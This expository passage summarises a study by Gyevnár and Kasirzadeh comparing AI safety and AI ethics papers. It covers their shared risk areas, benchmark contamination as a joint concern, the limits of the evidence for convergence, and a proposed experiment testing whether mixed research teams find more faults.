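Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) look for common ground in research topics rather than in a theory of catastrophe. They describe four ways of dealing with the divide: attacking the other side, refusing to engage with it, sharing conferences while talking past each other, and "critical bridging", which means stating disagreements openly and working together where possible.

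To see where that might be possible, they compared the 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They listed risks and remedies for each field, and one researcher assigned each paper up to three categories after reading its title and abstract. They treated it as a sign of overlap when a safety paper fitted an ethics category or an ethics paper fitted a safety category.

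A comparison of AI ethics and AI safety research found seven similar areas of risk, including systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor information about training data, and malicious use. The two fields often study the same problem for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations of AI systems so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Each field also has methods the other lacks. Safety researchers almost never involve the affected public in their studies, and the ethics papers did not examine ways to monitor the written reasoning of AI models.

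Benchmarks are probably the most promising place to start. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has memorized the answers. Fairness tests would then understate discrimination, and safety tests dangerous behaviour. A method for detecting leaks would help both fairness and safety researchers, even if they disagree about which danger is worse.

The evidence for convergence is weaker. The measured similarity between the two sets of abstracts rose over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Titles and abstracts also reveal little about how deeply a paper deals with a subject, and two conferences can't represent all of AI ethics. The paper omits sociotechnical safety, which is Lazar and Nelson's preferred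 approach and an obvious candidate for connecting the two fields, because the term's practical meaning was still unclear.

Shared topics may not end the conflict, because the two sides also compete for money and public attention. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* likewise finds significant overlap in what they hope AI will achieve, but people with the same hopes can still disagree about how to spend a limited budget. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately do not address funding or disagreements that may be impossible to resolve. They admit that confrontation can be useful where compromise would let companies appear responsible without changing anything.

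A small experiment could show whether collaboration between safety and ethics researchers is worth the effort. Funders could give the same AI system to teams of safety researchers, teams of ethics researchers and mixed teams of the same size, then ask independent engineers to count the serious faults each team found. If the mixed teams found more, funders would have a reason to pay for joint work even while the two fields still disagreed about extinction risk.
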